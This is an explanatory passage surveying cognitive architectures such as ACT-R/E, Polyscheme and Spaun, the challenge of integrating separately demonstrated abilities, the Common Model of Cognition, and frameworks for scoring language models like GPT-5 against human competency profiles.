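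That split limited ACT-R, an architecture from psychology. Its original "body" is a pair of hands for operating a keyboard, mouse and joystick, and its visual world is a computer screen. It keeps no memory of its movement commands, so a model can hardly improve a movement with practice. The same laboratory's embodied version, ACT-R/E, removes several of these limits. Trafton, Hiatt and colleagues (2013) explain in *ACT-R/E* that it represents space in three dimensions and can carry out movements in parallel when they do not conflict. It also stores movement commands as memories, which can exchange activation with other memories. After practice, the sight of a coffee cup raises the activation of a suitable grasp, so the system retrieves it faster.

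This mechanism helps explain why people are quicker to make a movement that suits an object in view. ACT-R/E leaves the engineering problem of recognising the cup to outside software. Trafton and colleagues acknowledge that their priority is explaining human behaviour. They say that a conventional robot-mapping program would locate a robot more accurately than ACT-R/E's spatial module, but would not help explain why people think they are closer to landmarks than they are.

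### Language within limits

Most architectures that accept language expect commands in a particular form with a limited vocabulary. Ymir's speech recogniser handled 100 words. CoSy could hold a sensible conversation in a subset of English about the colours and shapes of objects on a table. The narrow topic helped because the system could use the scene to predict what a speaker was likely to say, which improved speech recognition by a statistically significant amount.

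NL-Soar, an early system for processing language in real time, combined grammar with the meaning of simple instructions in a blocks world. For example, "put the block in the box on the table" could refer to a block already in the box or a box already on the table. Grammar permits both readings, but the scene will often rule one out. A later Soar system handles commands and questions in English and Spanish. Neither system shows that Soar could follow conversation on an unfamiliar subject, which would require more knowledge of both language and the world.

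DIARC's developers have worked on handling requests that sound more natural, such as "Can you bring me something to cut a tomato?" Taken literally, this is a yes-or-no question about the robot's abilities, and it does not name the object needed. The robot has to recognise it as a request, work out that a knife would serve the purpose, find one and bring it safely. A command like "bring the knife" would require only the last two steps. In 2018, Kotseruba and Tsotsos described this work as still in its early stages.

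Some architectures model parts of language in more depth. A model built in CAPS simulates how a person reads, including how their eyes move, how long they spend on words, how they analyze grammar and meaning, and what they later remember or forget. This tests a theory of reading much more strictly than checking whether a robot obeys commands, but it does not produce a system that can talk.

Developers who need a system to hold conversations usually add third-party software, such as the Microsoft speech kit in CORTEX's robot salesman. The kit makes the robot's exchanges more realistic, but its conversations with customers are scripted. Kotseruba and Tsotsos found that many demonstrations amounted to voice control, with little real collaboration between person and machine. Since 2025, projects such as *CogRec* and *NL2GenSym* have connected Soar to large language models, which have far broader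 language abilities than any of these systems. Nearly all of the added ability comes from the language model, so the old question of how much credit the architecture deserves is now more pressing.

### Working out what another person sees and believes

Social ability depends partly on perspective taking, or working out what the world is like from someone else's position. Polyscheme, an architecture that combines several methods of reasoning and representation, uses perspective taking to interpret ambiguous commands. In one example, a person tells a robot to go to "the cone" in a room that contains two traffic cones and some obstacles. The robot can see both cones, so it models the scene from the person's position to work out which ones she can see. If an obstacle hides one cone from her, the robot infers that she means the other.

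*Enabling effective human-robot interaction using perspective-taking in robots* (Trafton, Cassimatis and colleagues, 2005) connects this work to astronauts collaborating on a project. Perspective-taking is useful because people often leave out details that seem obvious from where they stand. If the person can see both cones, it cannot determine which one they mean, and the robot needs another clue or has to ask.

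Modeling what another person believes is harder than modeling what they can see, because people can keep believing something after it has stopped being true. Polyscheme can pass a false-belief test like the workshop's question about Sam and the ball. *A Cognitive Model of Theory of Mind* (Hiatt and Trafton, 2010) uses ACT-R/E to model how children learn to pass such tests.

Their model starts at a simulated age of about two. It can generate several beliefs that another child might hold about where a marble is, but it has no way to choose between them and always picks its own belief. As it gets older, it becomes able to suppress its own belief and select the other child's. At first it does so only occasionally, because of random variation in the choice of rules. Rewards for correct answers gradually make the successful rule more likely to be chosen.

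A second test also requires a prediction. A kitten moves from box 1 to box 2 while a girl is out of the room. When she returns, she wants to put a piece of fish under the empty box. She believes the kitten is still in box 1, so she will choose box 2, where the kitten actually is. To predict this, the model simulates her decision using its own rules but her belief and goal. *"Like-Me" Simulation as an Effective and Cognitively Plausible Basis for Social Robotics* (Kennedy, Bugajska and colleagues, 2009) describes this general approach, in which an agent uses its own knowledge and abilities as a model of someone else's.

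The model's fit with children's results is moderate. On the first test, its results had an r² of 0.51 (1 would be perfect) against the trend across many studies of children. On the second, it matched a finding that only about a quarter of children aged four and three quarters succeed. Trafton and colleagues accept that other explanations could also fit these data.

The developers then put the mechanism on a robot that patrols a building with a human partner. The two are told to patrol the south area next, then receive new orders to go west, but the partner heads south. The robot simulates her decision several times, giving her a different belief each time. The simulated partner goes west if she remembers the new orders and south if she remembers only the old ones. The robot concludes that she has forgotten the change and reminds her. *Accommodating Human Variability in Human-Robot Teams through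 Theory of Mind* (Hiatt, Harrison and Trafton, 2011) presents this as a general way to explain a teammate's unexpected actions.

People rated this robot against two simpler ones on seven-point scales.

| Robot's response to an unexpected action | Intelligence | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| Simulates the partner's beliefs | 6.24 | 5.67 |
| Simply corrects the partner | 5.00 | 4.64 |
| Follows the partner without question | 2.81 | 3.28 |

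Both robots object to the mistake, so the comparison with simple correction best shows the effect of the simulation, which added about one point on each scale. But the ratings measure how the robots came across, not whether they improved the team's work. The two test scenarios, a patrol and an office, offered only four occasions for using theory of mind. In an ordinary workplace, the robot would have to consider many more possible beliefs and would not have a short list of orders to choose from.

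A related experiment tested whether the robot could help people resume a story after an interruption. Participants memorised a story like a soap opera and were interrupted while retelling it to the robot. The robot used ACT-R's theory of memory to predict whether the speaker had forgotten their place, and if so repeated the last thing the speaker had said. Of 22 participants, 11 had this help and 11 did not. Trafton and colleagues report that the robot helped everyone in the first group who seemed to need it and gave little unnecessary help. The experiment was small, but its participants differed in age from the students whose data the developers had used to check the model.

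Behaviour that looks like perspective taking may have a simpler source. Children of about three and a half cannot yet fully work out what someone else sees, but they can play hide and seek. Trafton and colleagues followed one child through 15 games and found that she learned to hide inside or under things, and hid behind something only once. An ACT-R/E model learned the same kind of rule from comments such as "I can still see you!" The developers put the model on a robot, which hid from visitors to the laboratory and could then use what it had learned about hiding to search for them. Both the child and the robot could choose good hiding places without theory of mind, so choosing one is not proof of it. The false-belief tests are better evidence because a rule about objects is not enough to pass them.

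Other architectures cover parts of the same ability. Sigma has two mechanisms for predicting another player's choice in simple games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Very few of the 84 architectures have any theory of mind, however, and most demonstrations involve predicting a single belief or choice of one other person.

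### Motives and emotions

Social robots also need reasons to start or stop an interaction. Kismet has three drives: to engage with people, to engage with toys, and to rest. A drive weakens as the robot satisfies it, which lets the others guide its behaviour. The drives and outside events together determine the robot's mood, which it shows through its face, posture and tone of voice. It can express anger, disgust, fear, joy, sorrow and surprise.

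Kismet can also respond to emotion in speech without understanding the words, because it can distinguish approval, prohibition and soothing by the rise and fall of a voice. Kotseruba and Tsotsos credit it with one of the widest ranges of emotional behaviour in the survey, but its developers programmed the drives in advance, so it can look sad without having anything like a person's reasons for sadness.

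Some architectures use motives and emotions mainly to adjust other processes. MACSi's form of curiosity directs the robot towards whatever it is learning about fastest. In MAMID, the same failure may cause anxiety in one simulated person but not in another, depending on personality and goals. CLARION connects drives, personality and emotion most fully, and its developers have compared its models with human data on coping with bullying and on performing badly under pressure. Emotion affects decision-making in these models, but recognising another person's emotions is a separate problem. Kotseruba and Tsotsos found few, if any, architectures that could detect both the emotions and the intentions of the person they were talking to.

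### Creativity in letters, music and puzzles

Seven of the 84 architectures meet the survey's standard for creativity. One of them is Copycat, from which Metacat was developed. Both programs solve letter puzzles, such as what mrrjjj should become if abc becomes abd.

The most literal rule is to replace the last letter with the next letter of the alphabet, which gives mrrjjk. Treating the repeated letters as groups gives mrrkkk, which keeps more of the pattern. But m, r and j do not follow one another in the alphabet as a, b and c do. The group sizes in mrrjjj do increase step by step, from one m to two r's to three j's. Applying "next" to the size of the last group instead of its letter gives mrrjjjj. This answer carries over both the change and the sequence that made the change seem natural.

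A program that always follows the most promising interpretation may never find the third answer. Copycat runs many small processes that explore different interpretations in parallel and compete. It selects which interpretations to pursue partly at random, so it can follow unlikely ideas as well as obvious ones. A single setting controls the amount of randomness. Over many runs, Copycat occasionally finds a surprising and deeper solution.

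Copycat's small world makes the process easy to study but limits what its success proves. The program is given an alphabet and a few relations such as "next" and "same", whereas a scientist looking for a useful analogy first has to decide which of countless facts are worth comparing. But Copycat does change how it describes a problem while solving it, and Langley considers that kind of reformulation the hard part of creativity.

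Darwinian Neurodynamics approaches the same difficulty through evolution. It first searches its memory for known answers. If that fails, it generates variations on its current ideas, keeps the best and varies those again. The model reproduced the effects of hints, previous experience and working-memory size on people's performance on the four-tree problem, which asks how to plant four trees so that each is the same distance from every other. This is impossible on flat ground, but it works if one tree is on top of a hill. CLARION also models sudden insight. Its implicit level connects distant ideas and passes promising candidates to its explicit level.

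Three more of the seven produce art or entertainment. MusiCog analyses pieces of music and composes new themes from the structures it finds, as it did with a work by Bach. DAC controls a robot, and a separate program turns the robot's movements and internal states into sound. In AIS, animated puppets improvise stories with people by combining a fixed plot with recorded responses. SPA, the last of the seven, has a model of the Remote Associates Test. Whether MusiCog's or DAC's music seems original depends partly on the listener's taste. Copycat and the two insight models are easier to evaluate because each is a specific hypothesis about how someone arrives at an unexpected answer.

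### Number as a by-product

Quantitative skills are missing from the map, and the few examples that Kotseruba and Tsotsos collected are mostly by-products of other research. Modellers who built multi-column subtraction in Soar, ICARUS and Teton were studying how people divide a problem into smaller ones. A person calculating 52 − 17 cannot take 7 from 2, so they have to interrupt the first column to borrow ten from the second. Subtraction is therefore a convenient test of how a system handles subgoals, even if the system knows little about numbers.

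The remaining examples cover different parts of the workshop's quantitative area. GLAIR counted moving and stationary objects in a simulation, and SPA added two values using simulated neurons. ACT-R and CLARION have modelled people's performance on counting tasks. The workshop's list also included comparing quantities and measuring with simple tools, but in none of the survey's examples does a system measure length with a ruler. The closest example used a ruler to test iCub's grip.

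## Whether separately demonstrated abilities combine into one system

A row on the map combines work from many separate programs, so an architecture can have a full row even if nobody has built a general system with it.

### A full row from three narrow programs

Take an imaginary architecture, Tandem, and a map with six columns. Three groups have each used Tandem for one project.

| Project | Abilities shown | What the group added |
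|---|---|---|
| A robot that sorts parcels | Perception, actuation | Camera software and the shapes of 12 boxes |
| A model of people learning word lists | Memory, learning | Typed words and a setting that makes memories fade |
| A program that haggles over prices | Reasoning, social interaction | Rules about offers and a setting that keeps memories from fading |

All six cells are grey, but no program has more than two of the abilities. The six abilities form 15 pairs, and the projects have shown only three of those pairs working together.

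Suppose a customer asks for the parcel she returned yesterday. A robot would have to understand the request, remember her visit, recognise the parcel and pick it up. None of the three programs can do this. Copying all their rules into one agent would not solve the problem, because nothing connects the word "parcel" in one program to the box shapes in another. The memory settings also conflict, because an agent that forgets words at a human rate may forget the last offer while haggling.

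Kotseruba and Tsotsos reviewed 84 cognitive architectures and found that researchers typically demonstrate each new task with a separate model, set of parameters or knowledge base. For most of the architectures, these demonstrations therefore don't show that the abilities work together in one system.

Changing a model's parameters can decide whether an agent remembers something at all. In ACT-R's memory equation, a fact used once, 100 seconds ago, has a base-level activation of −2.30 at the usual decay rate of 0.5. At 0.35, the rate that one recent model uses for working memory, the activation is −1.61. If the agent can retrieve only facts with activation above −2, it can retrieve this one at a rate of 0.35 but not at 0.5. A modeller who chooses a new rate for each experiment may therefore fit the human data every time without having a single version of the memory that fits all the experiments.

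Some projects combine abilities. Rosie brings together language, perception and task learning in one Soar agent. Kotseruba and Tsotsos also mention robots with several skills for one job, such as selling (CORTEX and RoboCog) or tutoring (DAC). Other researchers join whole architectures. SAL combines ACT-R with the neural architecture Leabra, and ACT-R guides what Leabra learns. This uses the strengths of both, but someone has to build the interface between them.

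### Eight tasks in one model

The survey's main example of a model that switches between tasks without being modified is Spaun, which runs on the Semantic Pointer Architecture (SPA). *A Large-Scale Model of the Functioning Brain* (Eliasmith et al., 2012) describes it as a network of 2.5 million simulated neurons. Spaun receives images of 28 by 28 pixels through one fixed eye, writes its answers with a simulated arm, and can do eight tasks in any order.

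| Task | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Sees a handwritten 4 and draws it in the same style | Generally follows the slant of a digit, and draws 2s with or without a loop |
| Recognition | Sees a handwritten 3 and writes a 3 in its own style | 94% correct; people score about 98% |
| Learning from reward | Keeps choosing among three options | Changes its preference when a different option becomes the best |
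| List recall | Sees 3 2 4 3 5 and writes it out | Best at the start and end of a list, as people are |
| Counting | Starts at 3, counts on 2 and writes 5 | 419 milliseconds per step; people take 344 ± 135 |
| Questions about a list | For 4 3 8 6, says what is in fourth place (6) or where the 4 is (1) | No human data for comparison |
| Finding a rule | Learns that 342 gives 2 and 345 gives 5, so 340 gives 0 | Answers within 150 milliseconds of simulated time |
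| Completing a series | Sees 4 3 2, then 8 7 6, then 4 3, and writes 2 | 75% correct |

The examples come from the supplement to *A large-scale model of the functioning brain*, which also compares the series result with human performance. The task resembles Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which people choose from eight printed answers. People average 89 per cent on the five of its 36 items that need only this sort of rule. Spaun has to write its own answer, so Eliasmith and colleagues adjust its score from 75 to 88 per cent. They assume that on each failed trial Spaun would have narrowed the eight options to two and then guessed. If it had guessed among all eight, the adjusted score would be only 78 per cent. The raw score comes from just 40 runs and has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 60 to 88. Spaun clearly does far better than chance on these problems, but the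 adjustment is needed to put it level with people.

The list-recall result is stronger. Eliasmith and colleagues ran 40 versions of Spaun with randomly varied neurons, and 17 of 22 human averages fell within the model's 95 per cent confidence intervals.

Spaun switches between tasks using a model of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help select actions. The paper *Spaun* (Stewart, Choo and Eliasmith, 2012) gives the rules for a slightly smaller version with six tasks. To make Spaun recognise a handwritten 3, the experimenter shows it five symbols in turn: A, 1, an opening bracket, the 3 and a question mark.

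1. When the A appears, a rule puts a "new task" marker in the part of working memory that holds the current task.
2. When the 1 appears, the marker triggers a rule that stores the 1 in its place. Spaun is now ready for recognition.
3. The bracket triggers a rule that opens a route from vision to general working memory, so the handwritten 3 enters memory as the number three.
4. The question mark, together with the stored 1, triggers a rule that sends the contents of memory to the arm.

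For copying, the stored task number is 0, and the last rule sends the contents of memory through a connection that turns visual details into pen strokes. At every moment, the basal ganglia compare the current situation with all the rules, which are the same for every task, and suppress all but the best match.

The tasks also share memory. Spaun represents each digit and each position in a list as a vector, a long series of numbers. It combines each digit's vector with its position's vector by an operation called binding and adds up the results, so the list 5, 6 becomes

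FIVE ⊗ P1 + SIX ⊗ P2,

where ⊗ stands for binding. Reversing the operation for P1 gives approximately FIVE. To repeat a list, Spaun does this for each position in turn. To answer a question about one position, it does so only once. As the list grows, the result becomes less exact and Spaun makes more mistakes. In one of the supplement's examples it recalls 4 2 5 3 4 2 with a dash in place of the 3.

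This sharing means that some new tasks need few extra neurons. The series task needed only 900, which identify the task and redirect information, because everything else it required was already there. A new working-memory component would have needed about 200,000.

Spaun also uses the same basic settings for every task. Its timing is largely determined by four time constants, which describe how quickly signals fade at the connections between neurons. Eliasmith and colleagues took these from physiological measurements rather than fitting them to each task. The reward task changes connection strengths while Spaun is running, but this learning does not harm its performance on the other tasks.

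By the map's definitions, Spaun combines perception, action selection, actuation, memory, learning and reasoning in one program. This is much stronger evidence of integration than six grey cells from six separate projects. But SPA's row also includes creativity, which comes from a separate model of the Remote Associates Test, so even this row describes more than one program.

Spaun's eight tasks require different operations, but nearly all of what it perceives and processes is the digits 0 to 9, so I think Kotseruba and Tsotsos overstate the tasks' differences when they call them unrelated. The experimenter also tells Spaun which task to do. It cannot learn a completely new task or move its eye to look for information, and simulating one second of its activity took about two and a half hours. Spaun shows that several abilities can share one set of parts when the system deals with few kinds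 of objects. It leaves open what would happen with thousands of objects and no task labels.

### Extending a design that already works

Laird and Wray set out twelve requirements for a human-level architecture. They warn, as quoted by Adams and colleagues, that an architecture that meets some of the requirements may be impossible to extend to the others "while maintaining satisfaction of the original set".

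The quoted condition matters because adding an ability to a system can break one that used to work. Learning new rules can slow an agent's reactions (the utility problem), and neural networks can overwrite old skills when they learn new ones. In both cases, each ability works alone, and the problem appears only when one system needs both.

Laird and Wray also wanted tasks and environments that involve all the requirements at once. Adams and colleagues worked on this problem at their workshop and left the extension problem to individual projects. The two problems are closely connected, because tests that examine one requirement at a time will rarely reveal a conflict between two requirements.

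Attempts to extend existing architectures have had mixed but fairly encouraging results. Soar gained semantic and episodic memories long after its original design and still reacts in real time. Spaun's developers wrote that they knew of no limit in principle to adding brain areas, concepts or control of attention, though they did not expect the work to be simple. *Spaun 2.0*, Choo's thesis supervised by Eliasmith, describes a larger version. Choo reorganised and reimplemented the model, which improved its accuracy on list recall and on the two pattern-finding tasks. He then added the abilities to process full-colour images of 256 by 256 pixels, adapt the arm to unknown forces, and follow general instructions. The final version has about 6.6 million neurons and performs 12 tasks.

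Spaun could be extended without losing what it already did, but only after substantial rebuilding. This fits Laird and Wray's warning, which did not rule out extension. The most important addition is the ability to follow instructions, because it reduces the need for a programmer to prepare each task. Twelve tasks are still few, however, and a conflict between abilities might appear only when a system has to handle far more knowledge or a much less predictable environment.

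### The big switch statement

Adams and colleagues recognised that any long list of test tasks is open to a "big switch statement" solution, in which a developer writes a separate narrow program for each task instead of extending one design, and a simple selector sends each task to its program. The name comes from programming, where a switch statement checks a value and runs the block of code that matches it. A system built this way could pass every test on the list and fail at the first task that was not on it.

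Some people may think human intelligence is itself much like a big switch statement, and Adams and colleagues left this possibility open without wanting to encourage it. They also pointed out that many of the competencies on their list involve learning and generalisation, so even with a switch, the separate programs would have to be capable of a great deal of learning.

This reply is only partly convincing. A language program and a building program might both learn well without either benefiting from what the other has learned. One of the workshop's own tasks provides a better answer. An AI system in the virtual preschool has to use imitation, rewards and spoken instructions to learn to build a block pyramid, and it has to learn faster than it would without the instructions. A selector that picks either the language program or the building program will fail, because the words have to change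 how the system builds.

The developer could write another program for building from instructions, but the workshop's 14 competency areas make 91 pairs and 364 groups of three. Writing a program for each combination would soon be harder than finding a general way for the parts to share information.

The coffee test creates a different difficulty for the selector, because nobody tells the robot that it now faces a navigation problem or that the householder's gesture is part of a conversation. Adams and colleagues write that the robot "has to find the problems as well as to solve them". A selector that could do this in any house would need much of the intelligence the separate programs were supposed to have.

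For this reason Adams and colleagues proposed testing a few dozen related and fairly broad tasks in a setting that developers do not know in advance, such as an arbitrary preschool. This makes it much harder to prepare a program for each task. Such a test still allows specialised parts, as it should, since the human brain has them too.

Spaun resembles a big switch in that a code such as A3 determines which rules apply. But its selector connects shared parts in different ways instead of choosing between separate programs, which is why the series task needed so few new neurons. The same distinction is useful for judging language-model agents with added modules. Spaun therefore avoids the objection about separate programs, but it still depends on the experimenter's code, so it does not show that a system can work out for itself what kind of problem it faces.

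### What ACT-R, Soar and Sigma agree on

The Common Model of Cognition describes the parts that similar architectures share and how those parts connect. John Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom proposed it in 2017 as the "Standard Model of the Mind", named after the standard model in particle physics. They developed it by comparing ACT-R, Soar and Sigma.

*Evaluating LLM Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Models* (2026) lists the main components: working, declarative and procedural memory, and systems for perception and action. They interact in a repeating cycle. *Mapping Neural Theories of Consciousness onto the Common Model of Cognition* (2025) explains that most communication between them passes through working memory. Procedural memory can read and change everything there, while declarative memory can access only its own section, where it receives requests and returns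 facts. Both of these long-term memories contain symbols with numbers attached, such as ACT-R's activation values. Sixteen further assumptions describe how the components work.

In the Tandem example, a design like this would give the robot a place to combine the customer's words, the memory of her visit and the sight of the parcel, but not the knowledge that connects them. The robot would still have to learn that the word "parcel" refers to a particular kind of box, or a programmer would have to supply that knowledge.

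Researchers have tested the Common Model against brain activity with dynamic causal modelling. They propose which brain regions influence which others and calculate how well each network explains measurements from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). They then compare the networks statistically, weighing fit against complexity. *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition* (2026) reports that a network based on the Common Model "vastly outperforms all other architectures" in this comparison.

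This result supports the proposed connections between the parts over the alternatives tested, though a better network may not have been among them. Even a good map of which regions influence one another does not explain how to build a machine that can use all of them.

The model is deliberately incomplete. It includes only features that its supporters agree are necessary, and it doesn't have to be runnable as a program. According to the announcement of a *2017 Symposium* on the model, a missing feature often reflects a lack of consensus and is not necessarily unimportant. Researchers have since tried to fill some of the gaps. Laird and colleagues made a proposal for metacognition, and others have examined where language processing fits. *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition* discusses using mathematical methods to check whether an architecture conforms to the model.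 Such a check could confirm that the architecture has the right parts and connections, but not that the agent can cook or hold a conversation.

The analogy with physics has also drawn criticism. *Towards a Comprehensive Standard Model of Human-like Minds* (2017) points out that the Common Model has no obvious counterpart to the symmetry laws that would make it predictive. Researchers may not agree on which elements belong in it or how detailed its description should be. Settling on a precise model too early could push promising alternatives aside. Bello and Bringsjord, in *Two Problems Afflicting the Search for a Standard Model of the Mind*, question whether the evidence for convergence is good enough to support the project at all.

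Their doubt is reasonable, because the three architectures did not develop independently. Rosenbloom helped create Soar before he developed Sigma, and ACT-R and Soar both come from the production-system tradition. This shared history may partly explain why the architectures agree. Spaun comes from a different line of research and also has a working memory, separate systems for perception and movement, and a mechanism that selects one rule at a time. But Stewart and colleagues describe that mechanism as a "neural production system", so Spaun is not fully independent either.

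The agreement is still weak evidence that abilities can be integrated. Decades of work have led several groups to keep a shared working memory and a single decision cycle, which suggests this layout is at least workable for many tasks. But it provides little evidence about competencies on which the groups have not agreed, and most models built on these architectures still handle one task each. Rosie and Spaun are better evidence because they are running programs, and both projects began before anyone had proposed the Common Model. An equally direct test of the model would combine abilities that ACT-R, Soar or Sigma has so far shown in separate programs into one agent with one group of settings, and give it tasks that need several of them at once.

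## How present AI systems score on competency maps

Kotseruba and Tsotsos could record which abilities 84 architectures had shown, but not how well they performed, because the architectures had never been given a common test. Researchers routinely run common tests on large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Since 2025, they have begun to sort the results by competency and compare them with human ability, to map how proficient the models are in each competency.

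### Ten domains and 100 points

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the breadth and level of its cognitive abilities. Its list of abilities comes from CHC theory, the hierarchy of human abilities that psychologists derived from test scores. The list has ten domains worth 10 points each, and a total of 100 would count as AGI. The paper scores two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

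| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Everything from recognising letters to writing clear prose | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images in mind | 2 | 4 |
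| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information from recent experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas fluently; recalling facts without inventing them | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

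GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Ten of those points came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero, and 13 came from mathematics and reasoning. GPT-5 scored 29 of the 30 points available for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but only 28 of the other 70. Hendrycks and colleagues call this profile "jagged".

On-the-spot reasoning shows how test items turn into points.

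| Part | Example of a task | Points available | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Work out from several statements who is from Shanghai and has a master's degree | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Induction | Find the rule behind a set of examples | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Theory of mind | Mary picks up a can of crisps that has gone mouldy inside. Is she likely to know? | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Planning | Fit three cities into a 14-day trip | 1 | 0 | 1 |
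| Adaptation | Sort cards by an unstated rule, with only "right" or "wrong" as feedback | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the planning task, the traveller wants to spend four days in London, five in Bucharest and seven in Reykjavik, and has to meet a friend in Bucharest between days 10 and 14. The stays add up to 16 days, but they fit into 14 because each of the two travel days counts for both cities. The only direct flights are to and from London, so London has to come second, and Bucharest has to come last because of the meeting. The answer is Reykjavik on days 1 to 7, London on days 7 to 10 and Bucharest on days 10 to 14.

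GPT-5 lost two points on induction, possibly because it processes images poorly. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) discusses results on Raven's Progressive Matrices, the pattern-completion test that also inspired one of Spaun's tasks. Models given the puzzles as pictures did worse than most people. Given written descriptions of the same puzzles, the top models scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. Poor vision can therefore lower a model's reasoning score as well as its vision score. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that their domains depend on one another in this way.

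The scheme specifies tasks and gives examples rather than a fixed set of questions, and anyone can grade a model by hand using the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a company to raise its model's score by training on the questions, but two graders may give the same model different totals. The published scores have no margin of error. Graders judge models against the standard of a well-educated adult, but Hendrycks and colleagues did not give the whole battery to a sample of people.

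### GPT-5's gaps and what has changed

Khoja, who helped write *A Definition of AGI*, and Hiscott give benchmark results for several of GPT-5's weak areas. GPT-5 scored 70.8 per cent on part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, compared with 43.8 for the earlier GPT-4o and 88.9 for people. On MindCube, which tests memory for the layout of a space, it scored 59.7 per cent, up from GPT-4o's 38.8 but below the human average. The best models did only slightly better than chance at judging whether the events in a video were physically possible. GPT-5 gave false answers to more than 30 per cent of the questions on SimpleQA, which tests recall of obscure facts without internet access, so it got none of the four points for avoiding invented facts.

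Its three points for speed came from reading, writing and arithmetic. It scored zero on the other seven speed tasks, which include reacting to a signal and moving a mouse pointer, because it handled images and sound slowly.

GPT-5 scored zero for long-term storage. Hendrycks and colleagues found that it could hold a great deal of text within one conversation but kept nothing appreciable afterwards. It would need long-term storage to answer "Can you remind me what our grocery list is?" in a later conversation, summarise the ending of yesterday's draft novel, or format a balance sheet to a standard agreed earlier in the week.

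OpenAI has released several stronger models since GPT-5, but in August 2026 the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Researchers continue to use the old scores. For example, Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, used GPT-5's scores as their reference value for machine ability in September 2026.

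There is no newer total score, but after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test.

Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, released in November 2026, provides newer results for some of the ten domains. It tests whether models can answer simple everyday questions correctly every time, instead of just once (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). Its 544 prompts, some with images, involve skills such as counting blocks and reading signs, and are grouped into sets of four variations on one question. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that GPT-6.2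 Astra scored highest, with 92.4 per cent.

Consistency is a strict standard. If a model's mistakes are independent and it answers each prompt correctly 95 per cent of the time, it will get four in a row right only 81 per cent of the time. A score of 92.4 per cent therefore suggests that basic perception has become fairly dependable, though less so than most people would expect on such easy questions. This score cannot be converted into points for vision, because the exam mixes text with images and the vision domain also includes producing pictures and video.

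### DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, criticised earlier efforts, including the CHC-based score, for leaving out parts of human cognition and for lacking robust comparisons with people. Their framework, which Google DeepMind published in March 2026, has ten faculties. Eight are basic:

- perception
- generation, which means producing speech, text, movements or computer commands
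- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

The last two items on the list are problem solving and social cognition, which Burnell and colleagues treat as composites because each draws on several of the basic faculties.

They propose to measure a system in three steps:

1. Give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the system cannot have met the answers in training, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results.
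2. Give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large and representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school.
3. For each faculty, work out what percentage of the people the system outperforms.

The human sample matters because a raw score can mislead. Suppose an AI system and 200 adults take two tests. On a hard reasoning test, the system gets 85 per cent right and beats 150 of the adults, which puts it at the 75th percentile. On a test of counting objects in photographs, it gets 95 per cent right, but 180 of the adults make no mistakes, so it is at the 10th percentile at best.

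Burnell and colleagues expect a system that scores above the sample's median in all ten faculties to do well in many real situations, but they say that the link between the faculties and practical work still needs testing. Percentiles also cannot show further improvement once a system outscores everyone in the sample.

The three profiles in the paper describe invented systems. Profiling a real system would require good tests for all ten faculties, but Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI* announced a public contest, with $200,000 in prizes, to design tests for these four faculties and for executive functions.

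Results so far cover only parts of a competency profile. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by contest winner zxsimon, describes simple games that test executive functions. In some, the player either collects resources by hand each turn or spends several turns building a farm that produces them automatically, and the goal changes partway through. A Claude Haiku model, from Anthropic, spent five days building a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It wrote that this had been a critical mistake, then added "I must finish what I started" and kept building. In a battle game, Qwen3-30B found the best match-up on its third turn, but then spent about ten turns rechecking the others, until the rules reversed and its discovery was useless.

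Five human testers found the games trivial, though they are not a representative sample. The models' failures look like a real weakness in changing plans, but these examples come from small models and are weak evidence about the strongest ones. The designer also acknowledges that the games have no proven connection to performance at real tasks.

### How the choice of list moves the gaps

The two lists overlap less than their shared length of ten suggests.

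| Ability | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, mathematics, reading and writing | Three domains, worth 30 points | Spread over several faculties |
| Speed | A domain | Measured separately, outside the ten |
| Learning | Part of long-term memory storage | A faculty |
| Attention, metacognition | No domain | A faculty each |
| Social ability | Spread over several domains | A faculty |
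| Movement | Left out, apart from moving a pointer | Part of generation |
| Creativity | Partly under memory retrieval | Partly under executive functions |

GPT-5's three highest-scoring competencies would therefore not have their own rows on DeepMind's list. Faculties such as attention and metacognition, for which there are few good tests, would replace them. GPT-5's profile would then be less impressive and much less certain.

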